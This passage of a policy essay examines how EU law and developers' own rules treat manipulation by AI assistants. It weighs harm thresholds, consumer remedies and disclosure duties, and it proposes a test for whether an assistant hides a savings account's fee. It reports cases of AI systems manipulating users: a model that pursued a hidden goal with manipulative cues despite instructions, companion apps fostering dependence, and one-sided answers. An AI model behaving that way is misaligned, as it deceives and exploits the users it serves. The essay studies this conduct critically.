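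EU lawmakers have therefore limited their rules on manipulation in two ways. The AI Act covers manipulation on almost any subject, but only when there is significant harm. Consumer law doesn't require significant harm, but it applies only to commerce. These rules mostly don't cover manipulation that is neither commercial nor significantly harmful, unless it happens through the design of an online platform. For example, they probably don't cover a writing assistant that slants people's political opinions.

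### The case for a harm threshold

The European Commission argues that authorities should interpret the AI Act's prohibitions narrowly because they carry the highest fines, which could reach 7 per cent of a company's turnover. Companies facing such fines need to know in advance what is prohibited. Trained raters often disagree about which AI replies are manipulative, so a ban that did not require harm would leave companies unsure which replies it covered.

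However, a harm threshold makes the law narrower without making it much clearer. Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, calls the notion of significant harm ambiguous, and the Commission leaves it to case-by-case assessment. A company that isn't sure whether its assistant manipulates people must also guess whether a court would find the harm significant. But the threshold does make many doubtful practices legally safe, because they plainly hurt nobody.

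Requiring harm doesn't make a case easier to prove. Financial loss is easier to establish than damage to autonomy, but under Article 5(1)(a) an authority must prove the technique, the distorted decision *and* the harm. The requirement does limit the effect of mistakes. If an authority wrongly classifies honest persuasion as manipulation, it can punish the speaker only where someone has suffered harm or probably will.

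That matters most for political speech. Suppose a government agency could fine an AI company because its assistant manipulated voters, without having to show any further harm. The agency would have to decide which arguments about taxes or immigration respected voters' judgement, and the government it worked for would have an interest in the answer. Mill's reluctance to let the law police unfair discussion would be persuasive here even if a sincere official ran the agency.

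The concern about giving officials power over public debate is much less persuasive for savings accounts. An official who decides whether an assistant should have mentioned a $20 charge has little such power, and the charge is a matter of record. Ordinary advertising doesn't need a harm threshold to survive either. The consumer directive has applied to advertising since the 2000s without one. Perfume companies can still advertise, largely because the directive uses the average consumer as its standard, and a reasonably circumspect person doesn't take a perfume advertisement for advice.

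### The case against it

A harm threshold that applies to each person misses small losses spread over many people. An operator that takes $16 from each of a million savers gains as much as one that takes $16,000 from each of a thousand, but only the second has obviously done significant harm to anyone. The Commission expects its Digital Fairness Act to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026). That is roughly €30 per person in a population of about 450 million.

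Harm that builds up slowly is a different problem, though the AI Act can take some account of it. The European Commission recognises that psychological harms may accumulate without being immediately apparent, and says that short-lived effects may be significant if they occur frequently. Its example is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and leads some of them towards suicide. By contrast, an app that merely makes itself more engaging by seeming human is unlikely to cause significant harm. The apps that pleaded with users not to log off are somewhere between these examples. An authority would have to predict which users would become dependent, and by the time it had good evidence, many of them would already be dependent.

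These two objections concern harm that the threshold misses. They support rules that cover whole types of conduct, which Mill's principle of liberty allows, but they don't show that harmless manipulation matters in itself. Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act is a rule of this kind. The European Commission says one of the Act's aims is to reduce the detriment consumers suffer, but Article 10 doesn't require an authority to prove any detriment.

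The third objection is that people can have a complaint without having lost anything. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from a European consumer organisation, recommends that EU law protect consumers from all unfair practices "regardless of the harm they may cause". DSA Observatory (2026) proposes that exploiting a consumer's digital vulnerability should itself be a breach of the care that traders owe. Both proposals would help the woman even in the variant. But they need an account of what, other than its results, makes a practice unfair or exploitative, and people who accept different tests of manipulation will give different accounts.

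Legislators moved some way in this direction while drafting the AI Act. The first proposal covered only subliminal techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Later amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques and extended the ban to unintended effects. But the final text still requires significant harm.

### Bans, lawsuits and disclosure

Much of this disagreement comes from treating every legal response as if it were a ban. A ban with heavy fines can put a company out of business and discourages others from lawful speech that is close to what it prohibits. It seems reasonable to require significant harm in rules that apply to speech on any subject, but unnecessary in a narrower ban, such as one on false countdowns in online shops, because a trader who obeys it loses nothing worth protecting.

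A civil remedy lets someone go to court on their own behalf. Compensation would do little for the woman because she has no loss to recover, but she might want to cancel the contract or stop the operator from treating other customers the same way. Jones Day reports that the Digital Fairness Act would keep the right of consumers, organisations and competitors to bring claims over unfair practices. The bank that offers account B lost a customer because an answer hid its rival's charge, so it has a financial reason to sue even though she doesn't. Its claim would protect her judgement only indirectly, and it would have no such claim if it offered both accounts.

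A duty to disclose the fee is easier to justify without harm, because it restricts nobody's choice and burdens the operator very little. But it may have little effect, as with the "Sponsored" labels on e-books. It would also leave the one-sided answer incomplete, so a duty to state all charges would help her more.

Lawmakers could combine these responses by reserving the largest fines for significant harm, letting consumer bodies and competitors challenge misleading recommendations even if nobody lost money, and requiring every paid adviser to disclose its fee. The operator would then have to change the one-sided answer and disclose its fee. It might be able to keep the fear answer, unless a court found that answer misleading. That gap is tolerable if the alternative is a public authority deciding how worried a parent should be.

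### What developers ask of their own models

A company that restricts its own product isn't punishing anyone, so it can adopt a stricter standard than the state should impose. EU law gives developers some reason to do so. The European Commission expects a company that supplies a general-purpose chatbot to build in safeguards against manipulation likely to cause significant harm, and to bar its business customers from using the chatbot for prohibited practices. Two of the largest developers have written rules against manipulation that apply even when significant harm is unlikely.

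In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. Claude may appeal to people's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and may not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. It also may not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. These rules apply whether or not anyone is harmed. The rule on emotional appeals excludes the fear answer, because illness is no reason to prefer A, and the rule on false impressions excludes the one-sided answer. The wording answer is harder to judge, as it was under the philosophers' tests.

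The constitution's rule for operators, the businesses that use Claude, is narrower. It says they can't have the model manipulate users against their interests. An operator could argue that steering a customer between two equally good accounts isn't against her interests, and the argument would be stronger in the variant. The general rule against manipulation would still apply, but the qualification shows how easily a rule about methods can end up referring to outcomes.

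The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, prohibit the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. This rule doesn't require harm either, and it explicitly mentions the fault in the one-sided answer. But it applies to the assistant's own agenda, and the savings assistant is pursuing its operator's. We would have to rely on the document's separate passages about honesty towards users to condemn the answer.

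Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does require harm. In September 2025 the company added a capability level for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. The savings case falls far short of this level. Researchers at the company hold that manipulation always damages the process of deciding, but such damage alone would not bring a model to this level.

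The framework differs less from the other two documents than it appears to, because it has a different purpose. Google DeepMind uses it to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need extra protection, while the constitution and the Model Spec describe how a model should answer. A company could sensibly want both, just as a hospital has separate rules for evacuating the building and for being honest with patients.

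### Written rules and actual behaviour

A rule about how a model should answer is not evidence that the model follows it. Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro not to deceive anyone, but it still used manipulative cues to pursue a hidden goal. Their study does not show how well Claude or ChatGPT obeys its developer's rule against misleading people with true facts.

The savings case would make a simple test. A developer could give its assistant the terms of both accounts and an instruction from the operator to promote A, have a thousand simulated customers ask which account to open, and count the replies that left out the charge. It could then change the instruction to promote B and see whether the replies began to leave out B's lower rate instead. Outside researchers could run the same test on any assistant they can buy access to, without knowing how the developer trained it.

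A low count would be good evidence about savings accounts but weaker evidence about anything else, since a model that is careful with bank charges might still mishandle a supplement's side effects. The developer would also have to repeat the check for each new model, because training can change a model's behavior even when the written rule stays the same.
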